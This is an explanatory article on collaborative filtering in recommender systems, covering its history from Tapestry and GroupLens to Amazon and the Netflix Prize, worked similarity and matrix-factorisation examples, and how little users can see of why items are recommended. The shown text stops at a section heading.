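# Collaborative filtering and what users can know about their recommendations

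## What is collaborative filtering, and what do users see of it?

A recommender system is software that selects or orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond to them. The items may be films, books, songs, products, news articles or posts in a social media feed. The response may be a rating, a purchase, a click or time spent watching. Amazon, Netflix, YouTube and TikTok all depend on recommender systems.

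One of the two main ways to make the prediction is content-based filtering, which uses features of the items, such as genre or topic. *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) gives the example of a customer who buys the *Godfather* films on DVD: a content-based system might suggest other crime dramas, or other films with Marlon Brando or by Francis Ford Coppola. Pandora, an internet radio service that opened in 2005, chose the next song using more than 450 musical attributes, according to *RecSys 20×20* (2026), a guide to the field's milestones.

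Collaborative filtering predicts a person's response to an item from the responses of many people, and it can do this without information about the item's content. If most people who liked the same three films as Ana also liked a fourth that she has not seen, the system will recommend it to her, whatever its genre. Linden, Smith and York preferred this approach because content-based suggestions tended to be either too general (best-selling dramas) or too narrow (every book by one author). Many services combine collaborative and content-based filtering. Pandora, for example, later added listeners' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to its musical attributes.

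A customer who is recommended a film because Coppola directed it can check the director on the back of the box. When collaborative filtering recommends the same film, the reason lies in what many strangers bought or watched, which the customer cannot see.

The predictions draw on two kinds of feedback. Explicit feedback is what people give on purpose, such as a star rating. Implicit feedback is what the system infers from their behaviour. YouTube, for instance, ranks videos largely by how long it expects a person to watch them, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. A video that the user ignores counts as zero minutes, and one that the user abandons after a minute counts as one. Users know that a star rating gives the system information, but they may not realise that abandoning a video does too.

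The system stores users' feedback in an interaction matrix, effectively a very large table with one row per user and one column per item. Most of the cells are empty because each user has seen only a small fraction of the items. Collaborative filtering estimates the missing values and then shows each user the items with the highest estimates.

### From Tapestry to the Netflix Prize

The term goes back to Tapestry, an experimental mail system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues built it for people overwhelmed by electronic mail and newsgroup postings, and described it in *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (1992). Readers could attach annotations to a document, such as endorsements, and other readers could filter on them. Tapestry also used implicit feedback. Suppose a user had no time to read a busy newsgroup but knew three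 colleagues who read all of it and answered the interesting messages. The user could ask for every document to which "Smith, Jones or O'Brien" had replied.

Tapestry users wrote these filters themselves or chose ready-made ones from a menu. They knew whose judgement they were relying on because they had typed in the names. The method worked only for people who already knew whom to trust, and Goldberg and colleagues designed it for a system with hundreds of users.

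Two years later, *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) removed the names. The system was meant to help readers of Usenet, a worldwide collection of more than 8,000 discussion groups that carried over 100 megabytes of postings a day. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5 under a pseudonym. A server compared each reader's past ratings with everyone else's, gave more weight to people who had tended to agree with that reader, and predicted a score for each new article that somebody had already rated. The whole design assumed that people who agreed before would probably agree again. The software also recorded how many seconds a reader spent on each article, though the servers did not yet use the figure.

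With GroupLens, readers began to see recommendations without seeing how they were produced, and its designers considered this an advantage. They wrote that a reader "need not even know whose evaluations are actually used". Their reasons were practical. An earlier version had asked people to sign their endorsements with their real names, and a trial with seven people at a Schlumberger laboratory suggested that so small a group could not get the full benefit of the method. The designers expected that some people in a much larger group would be unwilling to sign. Pseudonyms and automatic weighting solved both problems, but readers no longer saw whose opinion they were following.

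Amazon moved further away from recognisable people by comparing products instead of customers. By 2003 the company had more than 29 million customers and several million products, and searching for the most similar customers each time someone opened a page was too slow. Software by the Amazon engineers Linden, Smith and York worked out in advance which items the same customers tended to buy, stored the results in a table, and then looked up items related to those a customer had bought or rated. According to *RecSys 20×20*, the label "Customers who bought this also bought" became a template for online shops everywhere. The IEEE Computer Society's account of Amazon's history quotes Smith and Linden's 2017 remark that the original algorithm had "spread over most of the Web".

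On 2 October 2006, Netflix launched the Netflix Prize, a public contest offering a million dollars to anyone who could beat its own system, Cinematch, by at least 10 percent. According to Sill's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, entrants received more than 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films and series over seven years, with an ID number in place of each customer's name. More than 20,000 teams registered. The winners submitted their solution in July 2009, about 20 minutes before a rival team reached the same score. Netflix judged entries by the error in their predicted ratings and gave no credit for predictions that customers could understand. The contest did much to spread methods that predict well using learned numbers with no meaning assigned in advance.

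### MovieLens

Much of what researchers know about collaborative filtering, and about how people react to it, comes from MovieLens, a free film recommender that the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. It started with data from EachMovie, an older service that a corporate laboratory had closed. GroupLens' *EachMovie* page puts that data at about 2.8 million ratings. Members rate films, receive predictions and sometimes take part in experiments. GroupLens publishes the ratings, and its *MovieLens Datasets* reports more than 140,000 downloads in 2014.

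An interaction matrix can be almost entirely empty. The file on GroupLens' *MovieLens 32M* (2024) page holds 32,000,204 ratings of 87,585 films by 200,948 users. A full table would have about 17.6 billion cells, so the ratings fill roughly 0.18 percent of it, or one cell in 550. It is this empty even though the users are fairly keen, each having rated at least 20 films, according to GroupLens' notes on the file.

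MovieLens also lets researchers compare the system's predictions with the person's own, which commercial platforms seldom permit. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site asked members to guess how they would rate films they had not yet seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compares those guesses, and the predictions of several recommenders, with the members' later ratings. Among the films the recommender had ranked in a member's top hundred, its predictions put the later ratings in the right order 56 percent of the time, while the members' own guesses did so 70 percent of the time. Users look at the top of the list, so they seem to be rather good judges of the output they see, even without access to the reasoning behind it. The finding may not extend to short clips by strangers, which offer almost nothing like the title, cast and reputation that help people guess whether they will like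 a film.

There are other reasons to be careful with MovieLens results. Its members signed up to rate films, so they know they are training a recommender, and most of their feedback is explicit. People scrolling through a feed give mostly implicit feedback and may not be thinking about a recommender at all. Predicting ratings is also a different task from finding something a person would want to watch. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) tries to fix this mismatch by having MovieLens users judge recommendations pooled from many algorithms.

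### What is in view and what is not

Someone who uses a recommender system might know three different things about it. They might know that software selected what they see, and that another person would see something else. They might know why a particular item was recommended, meaning which of their actions counted and whose behaviour the system compared with theirs. And they might know how the system works in general, what data it collects and what it tries to predict. Knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing the others. An engineer can understand how a feed works in general and still be unable to say why a particular video appeared. Similarly, a shopper may read that a suggestion is based on their purchase of a tent without knowing how the shop got from the tent to the suggestion.

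How much of the selection users can see depends partly on the display. The designers of GroupLens adapted three existing programs for reading Usenet, which used the same kind of prediction in different ways. One, NN, left the articles in their order of arrival and added a column of predicted scores, which readers could ignore. Another, Gnus, moved the discussions with the highest predictions to the top but still printed the score beside each article. Resnick and colleagues also expected that some programs would drop articles whose score fell below a threshold. If a program did this silently, its readers would not know which articles were missing.

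A shelf labelled "recommended for you" is closer to NN. Customers can see from the label that items have been selected for them, and they can compare the selection with the rest of the shop. In 2003, Amazon also had a link called "Your Recommendations", where customers could see why the shop had suggested an item, rate the suggestion and rate their earlier purchases. But the label covered only part of the personalization. Linden, Smith and York describe a store that changed radically from one customer to the next, with programming books for a software engineer and baby toys for a new mother. Each customer sees only one version of the homepage, so they can't compare it with others.

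Users of TikTok's main feed see only the videos it selects, one after another, with no label explaining the order. The feed relies on signals such as watch time, replays, shares and likes, and users don't need to follow anybody. Order also affects what people see on platforms where they choose whom to follow, because few of them reach the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 percent of the posts in their feeds.

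People who write posts are no better informed. When a platform ranks a post lower without removing it, followers are unlikely to notice, and the author cannot easily tell the demotion from bad luck because reach varies so much anyway. In a simplified simulation that Narayanan built for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, lowering the chance that a user would see a post by 10 percent made little difference to its spread, while lowering it by 20 percent cut the spread to a tenth. The exact figures are specific to the simulation, but this disproportionate effect helps explain why authors sometimes conclude that a platform has suppressed them when it has done nothing.

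A better label would tell users that items had been selected, but not why they got a particular one. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), an article about machine learning in general, the sociologist of technology Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. First, companies deliberately keep their methods secret to protect them from competitors or from people who would game them. Second, most people cannot read code, so publishing it would not help them. Third, the systems are so large and complex, and combine so much data in learning, that even a specialist with full access may find no explanation of a single result that a person could follow.

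The early systems show that one of these sources can be present without the others. GroupLens kept almost nothing secret. Its servers exchanged ratings by posting them to a dedicated Usenet newsgroup, in a format that Resnick and colleagues published so that anyone could build a rival server. A reader with the right skills could in principle have recalculated a score by hand, but most readers lacked those skills. Scale was not yet an obstacle, but the designers calculated that a million users who each rated 100 articles a day would produce about 10 gigabytes of ratings daily, a hundred times the volume of the news itself. No reader could get through that much, even if all of it was public. Amazon's engineers described their method in a magazine article, but the company kept the purchase records it ran on to itself.

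Narayanan objects to treating recommendation algorithms as black boxes too complicated to understand. It is simple enough to explain what they aim to predict and from what inputs, and Narayanan considers companies' secrecy about the details a separate problem. This is convincing for the general workings of these algorithms. It is less helpful to a user who asks why a particular video was recommended on a particular morning, because the answer may depend on millions of other people's rows in the matrix. Burrell's distinction between sources of opacity is also useful in practice, because a remedy for one source can leave the others untouched. For example, a law can force a company to publish its code, but the code may still mean nothing to the people whose feeds it arranges.

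## How does a system infer one person's interests from other people's behaviour?

GroupLens gave more weight to readers who had agreed with each other in the past. This weighting can be calculated by hand for four people and four films. Suppose Ana has rated films A, B and C on a scale of 1 to 5, and the system must predict how she would rate film D. Ben, Cara and Dev have rated all four films.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
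|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cara | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Dev | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

### Comparing people

User-based collaborative filtering predicts Ana's rating of film D from the ratings of people whose taste resembles hers. The system first finds the films that Ana and each other person have both rated, because it can compare their tastes only on those. Here, the co-rated films are A, B and C for all three people.

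Next it computes how similar each person is to Ana. The usual measure for ratings is the Pearson correlation, which shows whether two people depart from their own averages in the same direction:

sim(a, u) = Σ (r(a,i) − m(a)) × (r(u,i) − m(u)) ÷ [ √Σ (r(a,i) − m(a))² × √Σ (r(u,i) − m(u))² ]

In this formula, r(a,i) is Ana's rating of film i and m(a) is her average rating, while r(u,i) and m(u) are the same figures for the other person. The sums and averages include only the films both people have rated. The result lies between −1 (opposite tastes) and 1 (identical tastes).

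All four people average 3 over films A to C. Ana's ratings deviate from her average by +2, 0 and −2, and Ben's by +1, 0 and −1. Multiplying their deviations for each film and adding the products gives 4. The formula's denominator is also 4, so Ben's similarity to Ana is 1. Ben's ratings are milder than Ana's, but they rise and fall together. Cara's similarity is −1 because her tastes are the reverse of Ana's. Dev's is 0.5 because Dev agrees with Ana only about film A.

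A common alternative is the cosine, which treats each person's ratings as an arrow in a space with one dimension per item and measures the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, u) = Σ r(a,i) × r(u,i) ÷ [ √Σ r(a,i)² × √Σ r(u,i)² ]

*Amazon.com Recommendations* describes cosine similarity as a common way to compare two customers. It suits purchase records, which have no star ratings to average. It can mislead with raw star ratings, because ratings from 1 to 5 are all positive and the cosine between two people can therefore never fall below zero. Over films A to C, Ana's cosine is 0.97 with Ben and 0.89 with Dev, but it is still 0.54 with Cara, whose tastes are the reverse of Ana's.

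In a large service, the system then consults only the *k* neighbours most similar to the user. *The Structure of Social Influence in Recommender Networks* (Analytis, Barkoczi and colleagues, 2020) reports that *k* is typically between 10 and 50. Ana's example has only three neighbours, so the system keeps them all.

Finally, the system takes the weighted average of the neighbours' deviations and adds it to Ana's own average:

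prediction(a, i) = m(a) + Σ sim(a,u) × (r(u,i) − m(u)) ÷ Σ |sim(a,u)|

Ben rated film D 2 points above his average, Cara 1 point below hers and Dev 1 point above his. The top of the fraction is (1 × 2) + (−1 × −1) + (0.5 × 1) = 3.5, and the bottom is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The prediction is 3 + 3.5/2.5 = 4.4, so the system would probably recommend the film.

If Ben had given D a 1 instead of a 5, the prediction would have been 2.8, and Ana would probably never have seen the film on her list, even though her own ratings were the same. Her recommendation depended on strangers' ratings, and the system used no information about the film itself, such as its genre, cast or title.

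Cara disliked film D, but her low rating raised the prediction for Ana because the two have opposite tastes. The prediction is 1.4 points above Ana's average. Ben's rating accounts for 0.8 of those points, Cara's for 0.4 and Dev's for 0.2. An explanation such as "people with similar taste liked this film" would be true of Ben and Dev, but it would leave out Cara's rating, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase.

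Working with deviations also means that people don't have to use the rating scale in the same way. Resnick and colleagues give the example of two readers who agree perfectly, though one uses only scores from 3 to 5 and the other only scores from 1 to 3. When the first reader gives an article a 5, the system predicts a 3 for the second. Even a reader who mistakenly thinks 1 is the best score does no harm, because the correlation becomes negative and reverses the error. Resnick and colleagues could therefore simply tell users to "assign the rating you wish GroupLens had predicted for this article".

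Readers can learn how to use the system from the instruction, but they could not use it to check the system's output, because several reasonable versions of the method give Ana different predictions. If the system used only the ratings of Ben, her nearest neighbour, it would predict 5. If it calculated each neighbour's average over all four films instead of the first three, it would predict 4.05. With cosine similarities, it would predict 3.95. A user who knows only that a service compares them with similar people does not know which of these settings it uses.

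In 1994, it was not obvious that people who had agreed in the past would agree in the future. Resnick and colleagues cite an earlier study that found only very small correlations between five people's preferences for newswire articles. They suspected that a larger group would contain better-matched pairs. They also suspected that two people might agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so GroupLens kept a separate table of ratings for each newsgroup.

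### Comparing items

The system can also read the same table by column and ask which films attract similar ratings. This is item-based collaborative filtering, the approach behind Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought". A detailed academic account came in 2001 from Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues, in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*. They tried three measures of similarity between films on 100,000 MovieLens ratings, and the adjusted cosine gave clearly the smallest errors:

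sim(i, j) = Σ (r(u,i) − m(u)) × (r(u,j) − m(u)) ÷ [ √Σ (r(u,i) − m(u))² × √Σ (r(u,j) − m(u))² ]

The sums now run over the users who rated both films. The formula subtracts each user's own average, which removes the differences between generous and strict raters. To predict a rating, the system takes a weighted average of the ratings that the user gave to the most similar items:

prediction(a, i) = Σ sim(i,j) × r(a,j) ÷ Σ |sim(i,j)|

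For Ana, the system compares film D with each film she has rated, using the ratings of Ben, Cara and Dev. If everyone's average is again 3, film D has a similarity of 0.82 to film A, −0.41 to film B and −0.73 to film C. Only film A has a positive similarity, and Ana gave it a 5, so the system predicts that she will give film D a 5. It can tell her that it recommends film D "because you liked film A".

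The method scales better because Amazon could prepare its table of related items in advance. A person's record may change from hour to hour, but relations between items change more slowly, since one more purchase hardly alters the pattern for a product that thousands of people have bought. To build the table, Amazon's software went through the customers who had bought each product and noted what else they had bought. It could skip the many pairs of products with no customer in common. *Amazon.com Recommendations* puts the work in practice at roughly the number of customers times the number of products. The lookup time for each customer then depended only on how much that customer had bought or rated, not on the size of the catalogue.

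Sarwar and colleagues found that storing only the 100 nearest neighbours of each film, instead of its similarity to every other film, raised the speed from 550 to 21,505 predictions per second on a computer of the time. Accuracy fell only slightly. The average error was 0.738 of a point on the rating scale with 50 stored neighbours, compared with 0.726 for the full table. Item-based predictions were also slightly more accurate than user-based ones, with an average error of 0.726 against 0.732 in one comparison. The researchers did not consider this improvement large, so the advantage of comparing items was mainly speed.

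A useful by-product of item-based filtering is that it can give users a reason they understand. Desrosiers and Karypis (2011), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Neighborhood-Based Recommendation Methods*, call this advantage "justifiability". A service can show users the neighbouring items and the ratings they gave them, and could let users choose which of those items count for more. An equivalent explanation is harder to offer in a user-based system. Ana remembers film A, but she has never heard of Ben, and showing her his ratings would expose his tastes to a stranger.

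"Because you liked film A" accurately describes half of the inference. The other half, the link between A and D, comes entirely from Ben, Cara and Dev. If Ben had given D a 1, the similarity between the two films would have dropped from 0.82 to 0.27. In a real catalogue, D might then have been left out of A's list of neighbours. But if it had stayed on the list, Ana would have read the same sentence, with much weaker evidence behind it. The sentence may also suggest to her that the films share something, such as a director or a mood, when the system has found only that the same people tended to rate them alike.

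### Few ratings, new users and new items

Ben's perfect similarity to Ana is based on three films. With only two films in common, the Pearson formula gives 1 or −1, unless either person rated both films the same, in which case the result is undefined. With one film in common, the result is always undefined. A neighbour with a score of 1 may therefore share the user's taste across hundreds of films, or may have happened to prefer the same film out of two.

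Small overlaps are normal because the interaction matrix is so empty. If two customers each picked 100 books at random from a catalogue of two million, they would have about a 1 in 200 chance of sharing even one. Real customers overlap more than this, largely because they buy the same bestsellers, but a shared bestseller is weak evidence of shared taste. *Amazon.com Recommendations* describes a typical correction, which is to divide each item's weight by the number of people who bought it, so that two customers who share an obscure purchase count as more alike than two who share a bestseller.

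Sometimes none of the neighbours has rated the item. In the experiments in *Power of the Few* (Eskandanian, Sonboli and Mobasher, 2019), the software then used the item's average rating among all users. This is a sensible substitute, but it is no longer personal, and on a screen it would look like any other prediction.

The difficulty is greatest for new users, who have no row in the matrix to compare with anyone else's. Engineers call this the cold start problem. Four people at the University of Minnesota who tried an early version of GroupLens found that its predictions matched their interests fairly well, but only after a start-up period. Item-based systems need less data, and Amazon's engineers reported good recommendations from as few as two or three items. When a service has no information about someone, it usually shows whatever is most popular. In Amazon Science's *The history of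 Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, Vijai Mohan, who led a recommendation team at Amazon, calls this a cardinal rule of the field. A shelf labelled "recommended for you" may therefore contain nothing specific to a customer who has just opened an account. Other services ask new users to rate some items when they register, which at least shows them where their first recommendations come from.

New items have the same problem. GroupLens could not make a prediction for an article that nobody had read, and a theatre cannot use past buyers to recommend a show that has not sold any tickets yet. Designers often use content-based filtering until enough feedback has arrived. A recommendation may then be based on genre one month and on other people's behaviour the next, while looking the same.

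Someone also has to read and rate an article before the ratings can help anyone else. Resnick and colleagues noticed that this gave readers a reason to wait for other people's ratings. In the Minnesota trial, the four participants soon dropped a busy newsgroup about films because none of them was willing to read a quarter of it. Implicit feedback avoids part of this problem because people supply it just by using the service.

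Early ratings that are too low can also have a lasting effect, because people who would have liked the article may never open it and correct the score. Ratings that start too high are easier to correct, since they lead more people to open the article, disagree and bring the score down. Resnick and colleagues thought it might be necessary to compensate people, with money or in some other way, for reading articles with low early ratings.

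### Popular items

Popular products distort simple counts of what people buy together, even when data are plentiful. If Amazon had only counted what the buyers of one product also bought, a few bestsellers (Amazon Science's examples are Harry Potter books and rubbish bags) would have topped the list for almost everything. Its engineers instead treated product B as related to product A if people who bought A were more likely to buy B than the average customer was.

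This measure had a flaw that took Amazon years to find. People who buy a lot are more likely to buy any given product, so they are overrepresented among the buyers of A, which makes those buyers more likely than the average customer to buy B. Suppose half of all customers have a 2 percent chance of buying any given product and the other half have a 20 percent chance. The average customer then has an 11 percent chance of buying B, but among people who bought A the figure is about 18 percent, because most of them belong to the heavy-buying half. A and B would look related even though no customer prefers one product to another. Amazon corrected the error by giving less weight to the purchases of heavy buyers, and Brent Smith, one of the engineers, recalls a large improvement in the recommendations.

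The label "Customers who bought this also bought" was true both before and after the correction, so customers could not tell from it that some of the suggestions reflected how much people shopped rather than what they liked. Even the engineers, who had all the data, did not notice this for years.

A list of popular items can be hard to beat. When Mohan's team built a neural network to recommend films on Amazon's Prime Video service, it did worse than a list of the most popular rentals of the previous two weeks. Most people wanted recent releases, but the network had learned from viewing histories without regard to time. The team then trained it to predict what customers would watch in the following two weeks. On a new test, which measured whether a customer had watched at least one of six recommended films, the network beat the popularity list, and it beat Amazon's item-based method by two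 to one.

Evidence suggests that newer systems still depend heavily on popularity and on neighbours. In *Why didn't more people see it?*, Varasteh and Burke (2026) trained three collaborative recommenders on film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from the music site Last.fm. All three learn a numerical profile of each user and item instead of looking up neighbours directly. For each item, they recorded the share of users who received it among their top ten recommendations. They then trained a second model to predict that share from a few facts about the item, and it explained 83 to 93 percent of the variation.

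Content features such as genre, release year, a song's energy and whether it was instrumental had little or no weight. For two of the recommenders, the best predictor of a film's exposure was how often it appeared in the histories of similar users. For the third, it was overall popularity, with both films and music.

The finding about similar users should be treated with some caution. Varasteh and Burke calculated that figure only over the people to whom the system had recommended the item, and set it to zero if there were none, so the predictor already contained part of the outcome. They reply that they built their genre measure the same way and it still contributed very little. This only partly answers the objection, because a model that already has the zeros from one measure gains nothing from the same zeros in another. The popularity result does not have this weakness, because the researchers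 counted popularity from the original data. On Last.fm, popularity alone explained 60 to 70 percent of the variation for two of the three systems. A musician whose song reaches few listeners may therefore learn little from studying the song.

Recommendations also change the data that later recommendations are based on. People can rate or buy only what they have come across, often because a system showed it to them. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops* (2017) treats each rating as the result of either the user's own preference or the recommender's influence, and tries to separate the two using only the ratings table. In Ana's case, Ben may have watched film D only because the same system had recommended it to him. His 5 would still be his honest opinion, but the prediction for Ana would depend on that earlier recommendation as well as on his taste.

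### Shared accounts and influential users

The methods treat each row of the matrix as one person, although many households share an account. Suppose Ana has rated film A 5 and film B 3, and her brother, who has Cara's tastes, uses her account to give film C a 5. The account's similarity to Ben, Ana's closest match, falls from 1 to 0, and its similarity to Cara, the brother's closest match, is also 0. The nearest neighbour is now Dev, at 0.87, who resembles Ana only moderately and whose tastes conflict with her brother's. Either sibling could correctly conclude from the recommendations that the system had misjudged them, without guessing why. Amazon Science lists distinguishing between users of a shared account among the problems the company's researchers have worked on since the original algorithm.

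Users also differ in how much they affect other people's recommendations. Eskandanian and colleagues measured this by removing one user at a time and regenerating everyone else's top-ten lists. For each remaining user, they compared the old list with the new one, using a score that is 0 if the lists contain the same items and 1 if they have none in common. The sum of these scores is the removed user's influence. An earlier approach measured how far predicted ratings moved, but Eskandanian and colleagues argue that a shift matters only if it changes what people see. If Ben left the system, Ana's prediction for film D would fall from 4.4 to 4.0. Whether she noticed would depend on how many other films had predictions between those two figures.

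In film ratings, book ratings and records from a job site, a small number of users had a great deal of influence and most had very little. The algorithm's settings considerably affected how influence was distributed, but not in a consistent direction. Eskandanian and colleagues also tested a method that describes users by latent factors, and using more factors increased the top users' influence in the film data but reduced it in the book data. An engineer who adjusts such a setting to improve accuracy may also change how much influence different users have, perhaps without realising it.

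Analytis and colleagues applied the user-based method to six sets of ratings, covering jokes, faces, landscapes, visual art and two kinds of architecture, and measured each person's influence by adding up the weight they received as a neighbour of others. They summarised the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal influence and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. The average coefficient was 0.23 when the system used everyone's ratings, 0.43 when it used five neighbours per person and 0.53 when it used two. Using only the closest matches makes recommendations more personal but concentrates influence among fewer people. The averages are rough because four of the six groups had fewer than 25 members, but influence was also very unequal with five neighbours in the two large groups, which had about 2,500 and 14,000 people.

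The most influential people tended to have mainstream tastes, though their similarity to others varied widely from person to person. They also received the most accurate predictions. The system seldom draws on people with unusual tastes, and its predictions for them are less accurate. Accuracy differed by as much as 30 percent between the best-served and worst-served individuals in the two large groups. The influential people did not have to do anything to gain their influence, and the method does not inform them of it. Others may seek such influence by creating fake profiles.

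With the user-based method, an operator could tell Ana how much Ben had contributed by reading the figure from the formula, as in the example above. Eskandanian and colleagues note that this becomes difficult once a system has converted everyone's ratings into latent factors, because each person's ratings help shape the numbers that describe everyone else. To measure one user's contribution in such a system, they had to remove that user and run the system again.

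## Why can a learned taste profile not simply be read out?

Neighbour methods store everyone's ratings and consult them for each prediction. Most of the strongest entries in the Netflix Prize instead used models that condense the ratings into a short list of numbers for each customer and each film. A customer's list is the closest thing such a system has to a taste profile. A service could show it to the customer, but it would be perhaps 50 unlabelled numbers, such as 0.31, −1.20 and 0.08. *On User Awareness in Model-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Loepp and Ziegler, 2017) describes such models as opaque to users, who have difficulty understanding their profile and therefore why the system recommends certain items.

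### Matrix factorisation

These lists come from matrix factorisation, which gives every user and every item an embedding of the same length, typically 20 to 100 latent factors. The system predicts a rating by taking the dot product of the two embeddings. It multiplies their first numbers together, then their second numbers, and so on, and adds the results. If Ana's embedding is (2, 1) and a film's is (1, 1), the predicted rating is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

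Nobody chooses these numbers. The system starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until the predictions fit the ratings it already has. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, state the goal as follows:

minimise Σ [ (r(u,i) − q(i)·p(u))² + λ × (|q(i)|² + |p(u)|²) ]

Here r(u,i) is the rating that user u gave item i, p(u) is the user's embedding and q(i) is the item's. The sum includes only known ratings. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second penalizes large values, which stops the system from fitting the known ratings so closely that it predicts new ones badly. Engineers set the penalty's strength, λ, by testing predictions on held-back ratings.

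One way to reach the minimum is to go through the ratings one at a time and make a small correction after each:

error = r(u,i) − q(i)·p(u)

q(i) ← q(i) + γ × (error × p(u) − λ × q(i))

p(u) ← p(u) + γ × (error × q(i) − λ × p(u))

The constant γ controls the step size. Suppose Ana gave the film a 4, so the error is 1, and both γ and λ are 0.1. The film's embedding moves from (1, 1) to (1.19, 1.09) and Ana's from (2, 1) to (2.08, 1.09). The prediction rises from 3 to 3.66. The system repeats this for every rating, many times.

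Ana's rating has also changed the predictions for other people. For a user with the embedding (1, 2), the predicted rating for the same film has risen from 3 to 3.37, although that user has done nothing. The next time the system corrects that user's embedding, Ana's rating will affect the result and, through it, the embeddings of the other films the user has rated.

Koren and colleagues add terms for rating tendencies that do not depend on how well a user and film match. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more, and a critical user, Joe, usually gives 0.3 less, the estimate is 3.9 before the embeddings have any effect. These terms are easy to read out, but they contain little information about Joe's taste. His strictness lowers every prediction equally, so it cannot change the order of his list, and the bonus for *Titanic* is the same for everybody. The differences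 between Joe's list and other people's come from the dot product.

### Learning from what people watch

Most services have far more viewing records than ratings, and a viewing record does not say whether the viewer liked the programme. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, adapted the method to a television service with about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes. They split each observation into a preference, which is 1 if the household watched any of the programme and 0 if it did not, and a confidence in that preference:

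c(u,i) = 1 + α × r(u,i)

In this formula, r(u,i) is the number of times the household watched the programme, counting partial viewings as fractions. An α of 40 worked well. A household that watched 70 percent of a programme once has a confidence of 29, and one that watched all of it twice has a confidence of 81. If it never watched the programme, the preference is 0 and the confidence is 1. Training then minimises

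Σ c(u,i) × (pref(u,i) − p(u)·q(i))² + λ × (Σ |p(u)|² + Σ |q(i)|²)

The first sum now runs over every pair of household and programme, about 5 billion pairs. In only about 32 million of them, or 0.6 percent, did the household watch any of the programme. The rest count as weak evidence of a lack of interest, whether the household disliked the programme, was out that evening or had never heard of it. A profile of this kind therefore depends partly on the programmes a household did not watch.

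Hu and colleagues hold the programme embeddings fixed and solve for the best household embeddings exactly, then do the reverse, usually for about ten rounds, because there are too many pairs to correct the embeddings one pair at a time. They also had to guess when anyone was watching. If a television stayed on one channel, they counted the third programme in a row at half its value and the fifth at almost nothing, because the viewer might have fallen asleep.

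Unreadable numbers are worth accepting because they predict well. Hu and colleagues ranked all programmes for each household and checked where the programmes it watched the following week fell in that ranking, leaving out any it had already watched in the training period. With 200 factors, those programmes were on average 8.35 percent from the top, compared with 10.74 percent for an item-based neighbour method and 16.46 percent for a list of the most popular programmes.

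### Why the factors have no fixed meaning

It would be natural to look for a factor that measures, say, how much Ana likes comedy. Suppose the first number in each embedding appears to do this. Ana has a 2 and the film has a 1, so comedy seems to account for two of the three points in her prediction. But the system could have learned other numbers that fit the data equally well. If it turned every user's and every item's embedding through the same angle, all the predictions would stay the same:

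| | Ana | Film | From factor 1 | From factor 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | (0.71, 2.12) | (0, 1.41) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Turned by 90 degrees | (−1, 2) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After a 90-degree turn, Ana's score on the supposed comedy factor is −1. After a 45-degree turn, the film's score is 0 and the factor contributes nothing to the prediction. We cannot tell from the ratings which version is right, because all of them predict the same ratings. The penalty doesn't help either, because it depends only on the lengths of the embeddings. Turning the embeddings leaves their lengths unchanged, so the squared lengths add up to 7 in every row. The system's final version can depend on the arbitrary values it started from, so a service could train the same model twice on the same data and give Ana two different printouts.

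Turning preserves the angles and distances between embeddings, so the system can still measure which films lie close together, even though no direction has a name. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that the penalty determines whether those similarities are reliable. With the penalty given above, the angles are unique. Another common penalty applies only to the product of the two tables of embeddings, so it also leaves the scale of each factor free. The system could then double the first number for every user and halve it for every item. Ana would have (4, 1), the film would have (0.5, 1), and the prediction would still be 3, but the cosine between them would fall from 0.95 to 0.65.

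Steck and two colleagues, all of whom work at Netflix at least part-time, derive an extreme case in which every item is similar only to itself. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, and found that reasonable choices of scale produced very different similarities between items. A shelf of "similar films" based on such cosines could therefore depend on whichever scale training happened to produce. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues in reply that the fault lies in the training rather than the cosine, and proves that the freedom of scale disappears if every embedding must have a length of one. This constraint fixes the similarities but still leaves the factors without names, because embeddings of length one can still be rotated.

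Koren and colleagues nevertheless found factors they could interpret. They factorised the Netflix ratings and plotted well-known films on the two most important dimensions. One dimension ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience to serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The other ran from mainstream, formulaic films to quirky independent ones. The model used no information about genre or cast.

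This is good evidence that embeddings contain recognisable patterns of taste. It is consistent with the argument about turning the axes, because selecting the most important dimensions is an extra rule that fixes them. The rule does not guarantee that the axes will mean anything, and people who knew the films named them. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* were neighbours on the plot, and separating them took a third dimension. Koren and colleagues explained their closeness by noting that both are highly regarded classics by famous directors. They also expected some factors to be completely uninterpretable. Their prize entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions, so even a readable plot of one model would have described only part of what produced the final rating.

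### Why one past action is rarely the reason

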